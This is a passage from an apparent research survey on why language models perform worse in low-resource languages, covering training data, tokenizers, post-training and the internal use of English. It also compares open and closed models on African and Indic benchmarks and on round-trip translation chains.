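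A good compromise is to take a multilingual model and continue training it on the small language, as Zamir and colleagues did for Chichewa and Māori. Longpre and colleagues found that this beat training from scratch until training used 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The low-resource tier that Zamir and colleagues define has an upper limit of 2 billion words, so few small languages would ever reach that point. Still, text in other languages can make up for only part of a shortage of data. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which multilingual text helped low-resource languages about as much as enlarging their own corpora by up to a third.

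### Quality of the text

Small corpora are often dirtier than large ones, partly because developers sort web pages by language with an automatic detector, and even rare errors can add more wrong pages than a small language has genuine ones. Common Crawl has roughly 400,000 English pages for each Fijian page. If a detector mislabeled just one English page in 100,000 as Fijian, it would add four English pages for every genuine Fijian one, and four fifths of the "Fijian" corpus would be English. The same error rate would make no noticeable difference to a German corpus.

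Real detectors are probably less accurate than that in small languages. Chang and colleagues describe them as unreliable for low-resource web text, and also collected text from sources specific to each language. For 106 languages, they gathered more text than FineWeb2 contains, the web collection that Zamir and colleagues used for their tiers. Chang and colleagues attribute this partly to not relying on a detector alone.

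Some languages were left out because the only text found for them was the Bible. A model that learned a language from the Bible alone would see plenty of grammar but little of the vocabulary people need to ask about a phone contract or a prescription.

Machine-translated text is harder to spot. The main sign that training data contains it is indirect: Singh and colleagues saw higher scores on machine-translated Yoruba questions. Developers sometimes add such text on purpose, as Zamir and colleagues did, but translation systems are weakest in the languages that most need the extra text, so a model may learn the systems' mistakes.

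The evidence on the effect of text quality is much weaker than the evidence on quantity. Chang and colleagues could give their models similar amounts of text in different languages, but could not make the text equally clean or match the mix of news, books and social media. The case of Maltese suggests that good text can make up for a small web presence, although Maltese also has more text than Common Crawl shows, because of the European Union.

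### The tokenizer

A tokenizer's vocabulary consists of pieces of text that were common in its training data. A frequent English word is usually a single token. A script that rarely appears in that data may have few tokens, in which case the tokenizer falls back on bytes, the units in which computers store text. Each Khmer character takes three bytes, so a single character can become three tokens.

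One of M-GATE's examples is the Khmer sentence ខ្ញុំទិញខោអាវពីរឈុត។, which means "I bought two sets of clothes." The Khmer has 20 characters and the English has 29. The English takes 6 or 7 tokens at the average rate of most tokenizers. The last column below estimates the Khmer sentence's token count in the same way. The other columns give Burkert and colleagues' figures for tokens per character, relative to English under the same tokenizer.

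| Tokenizer | German | Thai | Khmer | Dzongkha | Tigrinya | Tokens for the Khmer sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini, Gemma) | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 10 |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 11 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5) | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 13 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4.5, 4.6) | 1.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4.7, 4.8) | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 23 |
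| Mistral, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 13.1 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 57 |

Google's tokenizer never uses more than 3.4 times as many tokens per character as it does in English, while Mistral's and NVIDIA's use 10 to 13 times as many in Khmer, Dzongkha and Tigrinya. Mistral's tokenizer uses 57 tokens for 20 characters, which is close to one token per byte.

The ratio of Khmer to English tokens can be misleading. It falls from 4.7 to 3.5 between the two Claude rows because the newer tokenizer uses more tokens for English. A Khmer sentence takes about as many tokens as before.

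Comparisons between scripts are also rough, because the test sentences differ by language and a character can represent more information in one script than in another. Tokenizers can be reliably compared within one language. For example, the same Khmer text takes about six times as many tokens with Mistral's tokenizer as with Google's.

OpenAI introduced its current tokenizer with GPT-4o in May 2024, roughly doubling the vocabulary to 200,000 pieces. In the launch post's sample greeting, the Gujarati version fell from 145 tokens to 33, the Hindi from 90 to 31, and the English from 27 to 24. Gujarati therefore went from needing more than five times as many tokens as English to about 1.4 times as many. The post did not include Tigrinya, which still needs 8.4 times as many tokens per character as English.

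These differences matter to users because developers charge by the token. A conversation in a script that needs more tokens also fills up a model's context window (the amount of text it can consider at once) sooner. Byte counts similarly overstate how much text a corpus holds in some scripts. According to Chang and colleagues, Khmer needs 3.91 times as many bytes as English for the same content, so a gigabyte of Khmer holds about as much as 256 megabytes of English.

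It is less clear how much poor tokenization worsens a model's answers. *Fairness in Representation for Multilingual NLP* (2022) gives the strongest evidence that it can. Its controlled experiments used small models trained to translate between the six official languages of the United Nations, in all 30 directions and with five amounts of data. Differences in performance between languages depended on how the text was split, and were no longer significant when the models worked with single characters or bytes. But all six languages have plenty of text, and the models were far smaller than a modern chatbot.

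The link between tokenizer efficiency and translation quality is less clear in M-GATE. GPT-5.5 is the best translator in the test, although OpenAI's tokenizer is inefficient on Tigrinya and Dzongkha. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super is the worst, and it has one of the two least efficient tokenizers. A model can translate well despite an inefficient tokenizer, but these models differ in too many other ways to tell how much the inefficiency hurts.

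### Post-training in a few languages

Developers concentrate their post-training on languages with many users or a strong commercial case. Burkert and colleagues place ten languages in their top tier because every major developer gives them dedicated post-training and testing. The tier includes Korean and Arabic but not Czech or Indonesian, even though Czech and Indonesian have larger shares of Common Crawl.

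The effect of extra training in a language is hard to isolate because the languages that get it usually also have the most text. In *Language Ranker* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which used 100 translated science questions per language, Alibaba's early Qwen 7B scored 66% in Chinese but only 32% in German and 42% in French. Mistral 7B did slightly worse in Chinese than in German or French. Li and colleagues credit the extra training that Alibaba gave Qwen in Chinese, but Alibaba, a Chinese company, probably also used more Chinese text in pretraining.

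Post-training also teaches a model to answer in the requested language and to decline what it cannot do. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, call the multilingual ability of current models "incidental", because it comes mostly from the mixture of languages on the web and few developers make it a goal. They asked five models to list the languages they supported, using 20 differently worded English prompts. Llama 4 Maverick's lists ranged from 1 to 183 languages. When the researchers had it write a sentence in each language it had named and ran the sentences through a language detector, only English passed in all 20 runs.

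The models seldom refused tasks in languages they handled badly, even when they were allowed to. In most cases they answered more than 94% of requests, though many answers were wrong or poorly translated. In long-form writing, all five models kept to the requested language in Joshi and colleagues' class 5. They did so at similar rates in classes 2 to 4, but at widely different rates in classes 0 and 1. If scarce web text were the only cause, models from different developers would probably fail in similar ways. The differences suggest that developers' choices also matter, although some of those choices concern pretraining data.

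### Working through English

A model can get a question in Marathi wrong because it misunderstands the question, can't work out the answer, or can't write the answer in Marathi. Round-trip scores do not show whether the model failed to understand the question or failed to write the answer, but researchers can learn more by looking inside the model.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers that represent it. The model then uses the last layer's numbers to predict the next token. A technique called the logit lens applies that final step to a middle layer's numbers to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

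Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, applied it to two open-weight models from 2024, Aya 23 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 400 English words, collected their equivalents in 36 languages from Google Translate, and had the models translate the words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu. In the middle layers, the models often had the right meaning in the wrong language. A model translating into French might first produce the English word and switch to French only in the last four layers or so. About 92% of the correct final answers had already appeared in another language in an earlier layer.

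English was the most common intermediate language, making up 48.5% of the correct intermediate answers in Llama 3.1 and 30.7% in Aya 23, which Cohere trained for more languages. Most of the rest were in other high-resource languages, and the mix of languages barely changed with the target language.

Bafna and colleagues then divided the failures between the two stages. Suppose a model has the right meaning for 70 of 100 words in some middle layer but translates only 30 correctly. It fails on 70 words, and it had the right meaning for 40 of them, so the translation step accounts for 40 ÷ 70, or 57%, of the failures. By this measure, translation caused more than half of the failures in 78% of language pairs for Llama 3.1 and 65% for Aya 23.

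The cause of translation failures depended on whether the low-resource language was the source or the target. When translating into Marathi, the models often found the correct meaning but lost it in the last few layers. When translating from Telugu, Aya 23 rarely found the meaning, even when the target was French. Llama 3.1 handled Telugu input better. It also translated successfully into Indonesian, which Meta does not list as a supported language. Bafna and colleagues think this is because of the amount of Indonesian in the pretraining data. If so, post-training would be less important, at least for single words.

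The method probably overstates the role of translation. It counts a meaning as found if a correct word appears in any of the last several layers, in almost any language. The final answer, however, must match a word on Google Translate's list, so a valid Marathi synonym could count as a failure. The results also may not apply to longer answers, such as a paragraph of advice, or to larger models, because the test used single words and two small models.

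In another experiment on understanding, Li and colleagues gave models a sentence and its English translation and measured how similar the internal representations were, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In Llama 2, the average similarity to English was 0.737 for French and 0.723 for German, but only 0.275 for Urdu and 0.236 for Kannada. This would make sense if the model never connects the Urdu sentence to the meaning it learned from English.

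The scores also follow each language's share of Llama 2's pretraining text, which Meta published. French and German had 0.16% and 0.17%, while Urdu and Kannada had at most 0.01%. But Welsh scored 0.396 with a share in the same range as Urdu and Kannada, and Chinese scored only 0.552 although its share was almost as large as that of Swedish, which scored 0.662. Shared script and vocabulary seem to matter too. A representation that resembles English is also not the same as comprehension.

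Neither experiment tests reasoning, since translating a single word requires almost none. The best evidence on reasoning is that GPT-5 scored similarly in Swahili and English on MGSM, which suggests that a strong model can still reason well when the language changes. The smaller GPT-OSS 20B did much worse in Swahili, and it is unclear whether it had trouble understanding the questions or reasoning about them.

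Models seem to have more trouble writing these languages than reading them. Mukherjee and colleagues had five models translate between English and 202 other languages. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 45.5 on a version of the chrF scale when translating into English and 35.4 when translating from English. Scores in different output languages are not strictly comparable, but the difference fits the results of Bafna and colleagues.

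### Can the causes be separated?

These causes are hard to separate in finished models because they tend to affect the same languages and one can lead to another. A language with little text gets few pieces in a tokenizer's vocabulary, which leads to poor tokenization. A developer who sees weak results in Tigrinya also has less reason to pay for post-training in it. Even the small models that Chang and colleagues built do not isolate a single cause, because each was trained on only one language and also had its own tokenizer.

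Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, reviewed the research and found that gaps often shrink in controlled experiments that equalize how text is split and encoded and how much of it each model is trained on. They conclude that much of the apparent difficulty of some languages comes from how people build models. This is persuasive about the languages themselves, but less useful for improving models in Fijian, because there is no more Fijian text to train on.

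Statistical studies of finished models can include more languages, but they have to rely on public data. Bagheri Nezhad, Agrawal and Pokharel, in *Beyond Data Quantity*, tested geographical, linguistic and resource-related features and found that a language's share of the pretraining data and model size were not the only important influences. For closed models, researchers do not know the pretraining share. Burkert and colleagues say that some developers exclude certain low-resource languages from training while others invest in them, and a language's Common Crawl share would be the same in both cases.

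Bush and colleagues cite a study that compared models' answers with the values people in different societies express in surveys. The amount of digital material in a language explained 72% of the variation in how closely GPT-4 Turbo's answers matched those values, but only 44% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o may therefore depend less on how much text a language has. But OpenAI changed the tokenizer between the two models and has not published the training mix of either, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference came from the tokenizer, more multilingual text or better post-training.

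## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

In 2024 the best open-weight models matched GPT-4o on school mathematics in English but trailed it by more than 20 points on the same problems in African languages. Open models have since improved considerably, mostly in languages with a moderate amount of text. In the hardest cases tested, such as translation through Quechua and Guarani, the best open models are still well behind a closed model from Google.

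### Sixteen African languages

Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024), in *IrokoBench*, gave 10 open-weight and six closed models the same questions in English, French and 17 African languages. Professional translators worked from English, or from French for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof. A coordinator for each language corrected weak translations before the translators received their pay. The published averages cover 16 of the African languages and leave out Vai, which has only a mathematics test. There are three tasks:

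- **Inference:** 600 pairs of sentences. The model decides whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing earns about 33%.
- **Knowledge:** 500 four-option questions from MMLU, on elementary mathematics, geography, microeconomics, international law and global facts. The team chose subjects that it considered culturally neutral and fairly easy to translate.
- **Mathematics:** the 250 word problems of MGSM.

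The table gives average scores in percent, using whichever of five prompt wordings suited each model best.

| Model | Access | Inference | Knowledge | Mathematics | African average | English average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 64.3 | 60.0 | 52.6 | 59.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 59.4 | 60.2 | 55.4 | 58.3 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Closed | 59.5 | 54.2 | 45.2 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
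| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | 58.1 | 43.0 | 25.3 | 42.3 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Open | 42.8 | 39.9 | 28.5 | 37.1 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open | 38.0 | 39.4 | 24.6 | 34.0 | 73.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 42.1 | 38.1 | 10.6 | 30.2 | 71.9 |
| Aya-101 | Open | 51.5 | 29.7 | 4.6 | 28.6 | 39.3 |

GPT-4o led Gemma 2 27B, the best open model, by 21.9 points in the African languages and by 10.6 in English. GPT-4o scored 27.9 points lower in the African languages than in English. Correcting for guessing widens the gap between the models. With each of the three tasks corrected separately and the results averaged, GPT-4o scores 49% and Gemma 2 27B scores 21%.

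Some closed models had a small lead or none. Claude 3 Opus beat Gemma 2 27B by only 5 points overall and did worse than it on mathematics, and GPT-3.5 Turbo trailed both of the large open models. In African languages, the best open models of mid-2024 performed somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

The average also hides large differences between languages. The next table shows the mathematics scores of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B.

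| Language | GPT-4o | Gemma 2 27B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.0 | 85.6 | −1.6 |
| Swahili | 78.8 | 73.6 | 5.2 |
| Hausa | 64.8 | 49.6 | 15.2 |
| Zulu | 57.2 | 34.4 | 22.8 |
| Yoruba | 62.0 | 22.4 | 39.6 |
| Oromo | 61.2 | 12.8 | 48.4 |
| Ewe | 8.8 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

Gemma nearly matched OpenAI's closed model in Swahili, which has more web text than any other language in the test except English and French. In Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo, both models failed. The closed model's advantage was largest in languages between these two, such as Yoruba and Oromo, for which OpenAI seems to have found or used enough text and Google seems not to have. With 250 problems per language, chance could explain a 5-point difference but not a 40-point one.

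### Language or reasoning?

Adelani and colleagues also translated the African-language questions into English with NLLB, Meta's open translation system, and gave the models the translations. Gemma 2 27B's score rose from 37.1% to 48.0% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 34.0% to 46.5%, while GPT-4o's fell from 59.0% to 49.6%. This left Gemma within 2 points of GPT-4o overall and ahead of it on mathematics, 46.1% to 42.6%. Much of the open models' shortfall therefore comes from the language of the question, not weaker reasoning.

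The translations were poor, however. Gemma scored 76.3% on the original English questions, so translating them into an African language and back through NLLB lowered its score by 28 points. In Wolof, the open models' knowledge scores barely changed, which Adelani and colleagues attribute to NLLB's weak Wolof. GPT-4o did better with the original African-language text than with NLLB's English because it understood the languages better than NLLB translated them.

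For someone choosing a system, the fairest comparison uses each model's better method. GPT-4o scored 59.0% reading the question directly, and Gemma scored 48.0% reading a translation. The 11-point difference is half the headline figure, but a Gemma user would need a second system to translate the question and probably a third step to translate the answer back.

Worked examples in the prompt also change the size of the gap. With five examples, Gemma 2 27B gained 13.2 points on inference and 4.9 on knowledge, while GPT-4o gained nothing on either. Some of Gemma's shortfall on inference therefore came from unfamiliarity with the task. In mathematics, however, GPT-4o gained 6.3 points from eight examples, while the open models got worse.

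### An older model that beat larger ones

Aya-101, which Cohere released in early 2024, has 13 billion parameters. Cohere built it by post-training Google's earlier multilingual model mT5 on 101 languages. On inference it scored 51.5%, ahead of the larger Gemma 2 27B at 42.8% and Llama 3.1 70B at 38.0%. It scored far below both on the other two tasks, with 4.6% on mathematics.

Aya-101 was trained on far more languages, which helped with sentence comprehension. But it did worse on knowledge and reasoning in every language, including English, where it averaged 39.3%. Wide language coverage in training did not make up for a weak base model, at least on tasks beyond comprehension.

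The Lingala inference test looks faulty, probably because its sentences and answers do not match up. GPT-4o scored 32.7%, Aya-101 33.5%, Gemma 32.0% and Llama 32.8%, all at chance level, and the scores stayed there when the models read the questions in English translation. Yet GPT-4o scored 61.0% on knowledge questions in Lingala. The Lingala inference scores slightly lower every model's inference average but hardly affect the comparison between models.

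### More tasks, and small specialised models

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023, since updated) brings together 22 datasets covering 64 African languages and 15 tasks, from part-of-speech tagging to translation and summarization. The one new dataset gives the model sentences in languages such as Yoruba and Igbo with the tone marks and accents removed, and the model has to restore them.

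GPT-4o averaged 59.6 across all tasks and Gemma 2 27B averaged 47.7. The gap was widest on tasks that need knowledge or reasoning, at 29 points on school science questions, 23 on mathematics and 20 on MMLU. It was close to zero on summarizing and restoring tone marks, and Gemma beat GPT-4o at identifying names of people and places, 50.8 to 40.7. The scales differ between tasks, so the overall average is only a rough guide. About 60% of the languages appear in fewer than five of the datasets, so the results are limited evidence about most of them.

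Where labelled data existed, Ojo and colleagues also tested small models fine-tuned (trained further) on a single task. Most were versions of AfroXLMR, an open model for African languages. The fine-tuned models averaged 70.4 on the tasks they covered, against 58.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 58.1 for GPT-4o. They did much better than the closed models at picking out names (84.6) and at sorting requests such as "freeze account" into 40 types (93.7, against 74.0 for GPT-4o). The closed models were slightly ahead on inference and topic classification.

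Adelani and colleagues similarly found that a version of AfroXLMR with 559 million parameters scored 65.7% on their inference task, against 64.3% for GPT-4o. AfroXLMR had been trained on 400,000 English examples of the task and none in African languages. Models like this cannot chat or answer general questions, but in 2024 a small open model was a better choice than any large one, closed or open, for someone who had labelled data and needed to sort messages in Hausa.

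*Uhura* (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024) tested models on science questions for children aged 8 to 13 in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B scored almost the same in English, at 94.9% and 95.0%, but averaged 77.0% and 42.9% in the six African languages, a gap of 34 points. In those languages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 73.8% and Llama 3.1 70B 40.3%, while OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, reached 92.4%. Gemma's 27.8% in Yoruba was barely better than guessing.

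Bayes and colleagues also translated TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions in health, law, finance and other areas. GPT-4o chose the true answer 58.1% of the time in the African languages and Gemma 43.5%, compared with 80.4% and 73.6% in English. The gap between the open and closed models is smaller on this test, but Gemma still chose a false answer more than half the time in the African languages, which makes it a poor choice for medical questions in a language such as Amharic.

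OpenAI paid for this work and three of its employees co-wrote it, but the results agree with those of the other two studies. AfroBench includes the same science questions and gives a smaller difference, 85.7 to 56.3. Ojo and colleagues report each model's score with its best prompt, while Bayes and colleagues average over five prompts. That probably explains most of the discrepancy, because open models lose more from a badly chosen prompt.

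None of these three studies tested Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024. Ojo and colleagues left it out because of the cost. The figures therefore describe open models that a university or small company could run, and they may overstate how far the best available open model trails closed ones.

### From one open generation to the next

Meta's Llama 3 improved on Llama 2 in many languages. In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) post-trained several pretrained models on the same small set of 3,200 conversations, so that differences between the models mostly reflected pretraining. They gave each model 300 open-ended requests in up to 16 languages, including English, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. An answer in the wrong language automatically got a 1.

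In tests reported in an appendix written after Llama 3 came out, its 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in most languages other than English. It did better in Vietnamese, Greek and Hindi but remained weak in Icelandic. Meta had trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion and had enlarged the tokenizer's vocabulary from 32,000 pieces to 128,000. Either change could have helped, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

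The evidence comes from a single test in which one language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, graded another's answers. Kew and colleagues found that it scored answers in non-Latin scripts slightly too high, but that should raise both Llama generations' scores about equally. A more serious worry is that fluent nonsense can pass for a good answer. The smaller Llama 2's answers in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic passed an automatic language check, but the researchers found that most made no sense.

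The move from Llama 2 to Llama 3 brought much smaller gains in African languages. On AfroBench, the average rose from 22.5 for Llama 2 7B to 28.6 for Llama 3 8B and 29.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU, the three models scored 25.6%, 27.4% and 31.4%, while random guessing would score 25%.

Google's Gemma models improved faster. On the full AfroBench, Gemma 1.1 7B averaged 29.1 and Gemma 2 9B averaged 42.9. Ojo and colleagues later tested newer models on a shorter version, with seven tasks in 14 African languages. Gemma 3 27B scored 52.6 in those languages, against 43.5 for the same-sized Gemma 2 27B. Gemma 3's English score fell slightly, from 80.6 to 79.5, and it scored lower than Gemma 2 on translation into African languages.

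Meanwhile, the best closed score on this shorter test rose only from 66.0 for GPT-4o to 67.0 for GPT-4.1, and the gap between the best closed and best open models shrank from about 22 points to about 14. Gemma 3 in 2025 still scored well below GPT-4o's August 2024 result.

Llama 4 Maverick's average of 49.7 is too low to be reliable. It scored 25% on English reading comprehension and 11.2% on English knowledge questions (MMLU), which is worse than guessing. Since it solved 97.6% of English mathematics problems, the marking program almost certainly failed to read its answers on those two tasks. On the other five tasks, Llama 4 averaged about 62 in the African languages, against 70 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 69 for GPT-4.1 and 66 for GPT-4o. By this measure, the best open model tested was about 9 points behind the best closed one, though it beat GPT-4.1 on mathematics, 65.0% to 59.9%.

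### Does a larger model help?

Developers of closed models do not publish their models' sizes, but these models are probably larger than most of the open ones in these tests. If size were the main difference, larger open models would catch up.

Results in Bengali give this idea some support. Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Script Fragmentation and Format*, translated eight English tests into Bengali with GPT-4o mini and gave both versions to 10 open models. A GPT-based judge marked the answers. The smallest Llama, with 3 billion parameters, scored 30 points lower in Bengali than in English, and the two 70-billion-parameter versions scored about 10 points lower. The gap fell from 30 points at 7 billion parameters to 9 at 72 billion in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and from 30 at 7 billion to about 12 at 24 billion in Mistral's models.

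No one checked the machine translations individually, so some of the remaining gap may come from translation errors. Models also have far more text to learn from in Bengali than in Ewe. More than 230 million people speak Bengali, and one curated collection holds roughly 30 billion tokens of it.

Three studies tested the same two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, in different groups of languages. The Indic figures come from *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which tests instruction-following. The tasks differ, so only the direction of change within each row is comparable.

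| Languages | Score at 8B | Gap from English at 8B | Score at 70B | Gap from English at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 49.6 | 17.3 | 74.8 | 9.5 |
| 14 Indic languages | 38.2 | 43.4 | 60.6 | 27.9 |
| 16 African languages | 24.9 | 32.6 | 34.0 | 39.5 |

The larger model did better everywhere, but the gap with English shrank in the Indian languages and grew in the African ones, because the extra size helped English more than it helped them. Gemma 2's gap in the African languages also grew, from 32.7 points at 9 billion parameters to 39.2 at 27 billion. This fits the scaling law described earlier, in which a larger model cannot make up for too little training text.

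Increasing model size also brings diminishing returns. On IndicIFEval, Gemma 3's average in the Indian languages rose from 26.1% with 1 billion parameters to 60.1% with 4 billion, 73.6% with 12 billion and 76.1% with 27 billion. Qwen3 levelled off at about the same point.

Bhowmik and colleagues also found that strict format checks can distort the scores of open models. Their prompts asked for answers in a fixed form, and a program marked anything else as wrong. By that marking, Qwen2.5 72B scored 29.5 points lower in Bengali than in English, compared with 8.9 points lower by the judge's marking, because it broke the format in a quarter of its Bengali answers. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 70 billion parameters appeared to be 18 points better in Bengali because it broke the format more often in English. When a model broke the format in fewer than 5% of its answers in both languages, the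 two ways of marking agreed within about 5 points.

The judge was unreliable on one of the eight tests, and the mathematics results contain anomalies. One anomaly makes Llama 3.1 8B's gap look too small. Without mathematics, the gap would be about 24 points instead of 17, so the benefit of model size in Bengali is probably larger than the table shows.

### Instruction-following in Indian languages

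In 2026, Jayakumar and colleagues compared newer open models with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in 14 Indic languages. They translated English prompts with checkable rules, like those in Ojewale and colleagues' instruction-following test, and adapted the content, for example by replacing the US president with India's prime minister. Native speakers removed faulty translations. The results below cover the 321 prompts that passed this check in every language. The score is the percentage of prompts for which a model obeyed every rule.

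| Model | Access | English | Indic average | Hindi | Odia | Sanskrit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 95.3 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 95.0 | 88.9 | 92.8 | 89.1 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 91.9 | 79.8 | 88.8 | 75.4 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 88.2 | 76.1 | 85.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | Open | 87.2 | 72.8 | 78.5 | 70.4 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 91.6 | 72.0 | 79.4 | 63.5 | 67.3 |
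| Llama 3.1 70B | Open | 88.5 | 60.6 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 |

Gemma 3 27B follows instructions almost as well in Hindi as in English, with a gap of about 3 points, but the gap is 19 points in Odia and 23 in Sanskrit. GPT-5's gaps in the same three languages are 2, 6 and 15 points. Jayakumar and colleagues report an average gap for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B of about 3 points in Hindi and 18 in Odia and Sanskrit. The scores in the table give averages of about 8 points in Hindi and 24 in the other two languages, so the 3-point Hindi gap holds only for Gemma.

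A model can score nearly as well in another language as it does in English and still trail the best closed model. Gemma's 85.0% in Hindi is nearly 8 points below GPT-5. Gemma trails GPT-5 mini, a smaller closed model, by only about 4 points on average, which is within the margin of error for a single language.

Llama 3.3 70B came out five months after Llama 3.1 70B and is the same size, but it scored 3 points higher in English and 11 points higher in the Indic languages. This suggests that open developers could still make easy gains in languages with a fair amount of text.

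Some failures appear only when the prompt is in one language and the answer must be in another. When a prompt in an Indian language called for an English answer, the Llama and Aya families scored more than 50 points lower than on the English version of the same prompt. They either answered in the prompt's language or ignored the rule about capital letters. The Gemma family lost only 8 points.

The same study has a second set of prompts, which Gemini 2.5 wrote from Indian texts instead of translating English ones. On these, GPT-5 scored 75.9%, followed by the open models Qwen3 14B (70.0%), Llama 3.1 8B (64.1%) and Gemma 3 27B (63.3%), then Gemini 3 Pro (62.6%). Since even Llama 3.1 8B beat Gemini 3 Pro, these scores are weak evidence that open models are catching up. The prompts cover only six kinds of rule, mostly about keywords and counts of sentences or paragraphs, so the scores probably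 reflect how well a model counts more than how well it writes Odia.

### Chains of translations

The best evidence on current open models in low-resource languages comes from LiT (Lost in Translation), a round-trip test in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026). In LiT, a model translates a paragraph from English through four languages in a row and back to English, whereas M-GATE, described earlier, uses one language in between. The African chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American chain through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Six other chains connect languages with more text.

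Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, compares the final English with the original. It deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as an invented statement. A text passes with a score of 80 or more, so one critical error normally fails it. The table shows the percentage of the 200 texts that passed.

| Model | Access | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | African chain | South American chain |
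|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 97.0 | 94.7 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 89.0 | 81.3 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, reasoning mode | Open | 89.5 | 82.0 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| GLM-5, reasoning mode | Open | 89.8 | 80.0 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 72.7 | 52.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

In well-resourced languages, the best open models are 7 or 8 points behind Gemini 3 Flash. Averaged over the African and South American chains, though, Gemini passes 59.2% of texts and the best open model, Gemma 4 31B, passes 32.0%. Most open models score close to zero on these two chains. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 passes 0.2% of texts without reasoning and 1.2% with it. Alibaba does not list Quechua or Amharic among the model's supported languages.

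The improvement from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 is the largest between open generations in any of these studies. The two models are similar in size, but the pass rate on the African chain rose from 2% to 60%. Gemma 4 also beat the far larger Qwen3.5 there, so what goes into training evidently matters more than the number of parameters. In South America, however, Gemma 4's pass rate was 4%, compared with 15% for Qwen3.5.

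Small differences between models on a single translation grow over a chain. The African chain has five translations, counting the return to English. If errors at each step are independent, a model that preserves a text's meaning in 90% of its translations would pass 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the texts, and one that does so in 80% would pass 0.8⁵, or 33%. These figures almost exactly match the averages of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, respectively. The steps are not equally hard, since Swahili and Arabic are easier than Amharic, but the 27-point difference between the two models on the chains may correspond to only about 10 points on a single translation.

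LiT has other limits. Skorobogat and colleagues found that its rankings correlate closely (0.94) with the preferences of users on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers. But they compared only six versions of open models in seven languages, all high-resource ones such as French and Korean, so the result does not show that speakers of Hausa or Guarani would agree with the scores. Each chain also mixes languages, so a failure in the South American chain could come from Quechua, Guarani or both.

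Gemini 3 Flash is the only closed model in LiT, and Google sells it as a fast, cheaper model below Gemini 3 Pro. The gap between the strongest closed and open models could therefore be larger than LiT shows. No comparable test yet covers the newest closed models of late 2026.

### The case for adapting open models

Even if closed models score higher, outsiders can adapt an open model to their own language without waiting for its developer to do it, as Zamir and colleagues did for Chichewa and Māori.

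Results for general chat models in African languages have been disappointing so far. LLaMAX 8B, a version of Llama 3 8B with further pretraining on 100 languages, averaged 30.0 on AfroBench, against 28.6 for the original. On IrokoBench it gained 2.4 points in the African languages but lost 14 in English, falling from 52.8 to 38.5. The English loss may come partly from its post-training, which used only a simple set of English instructions.

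AfroLlama 8B received extra training in Swahili, Xhosa, Zulu, Yoruba and Hausa, which helped in some of those languages on Bayes and colleagues' science questions. In Zulu it scored 40.9%, against 26.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 38.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. It beat the 8B Llama by 7 points in Yoruba and 6 in Hausa, but by almost nothing in Swahili, and it scored slightly lower in Amharic, which was not part of its extra training. But its average on AfroBench was 19.3, worse than the unadapted Llama 3 8B, and it scored 0.0 on parts of speech and 0.8 on sorting requests.

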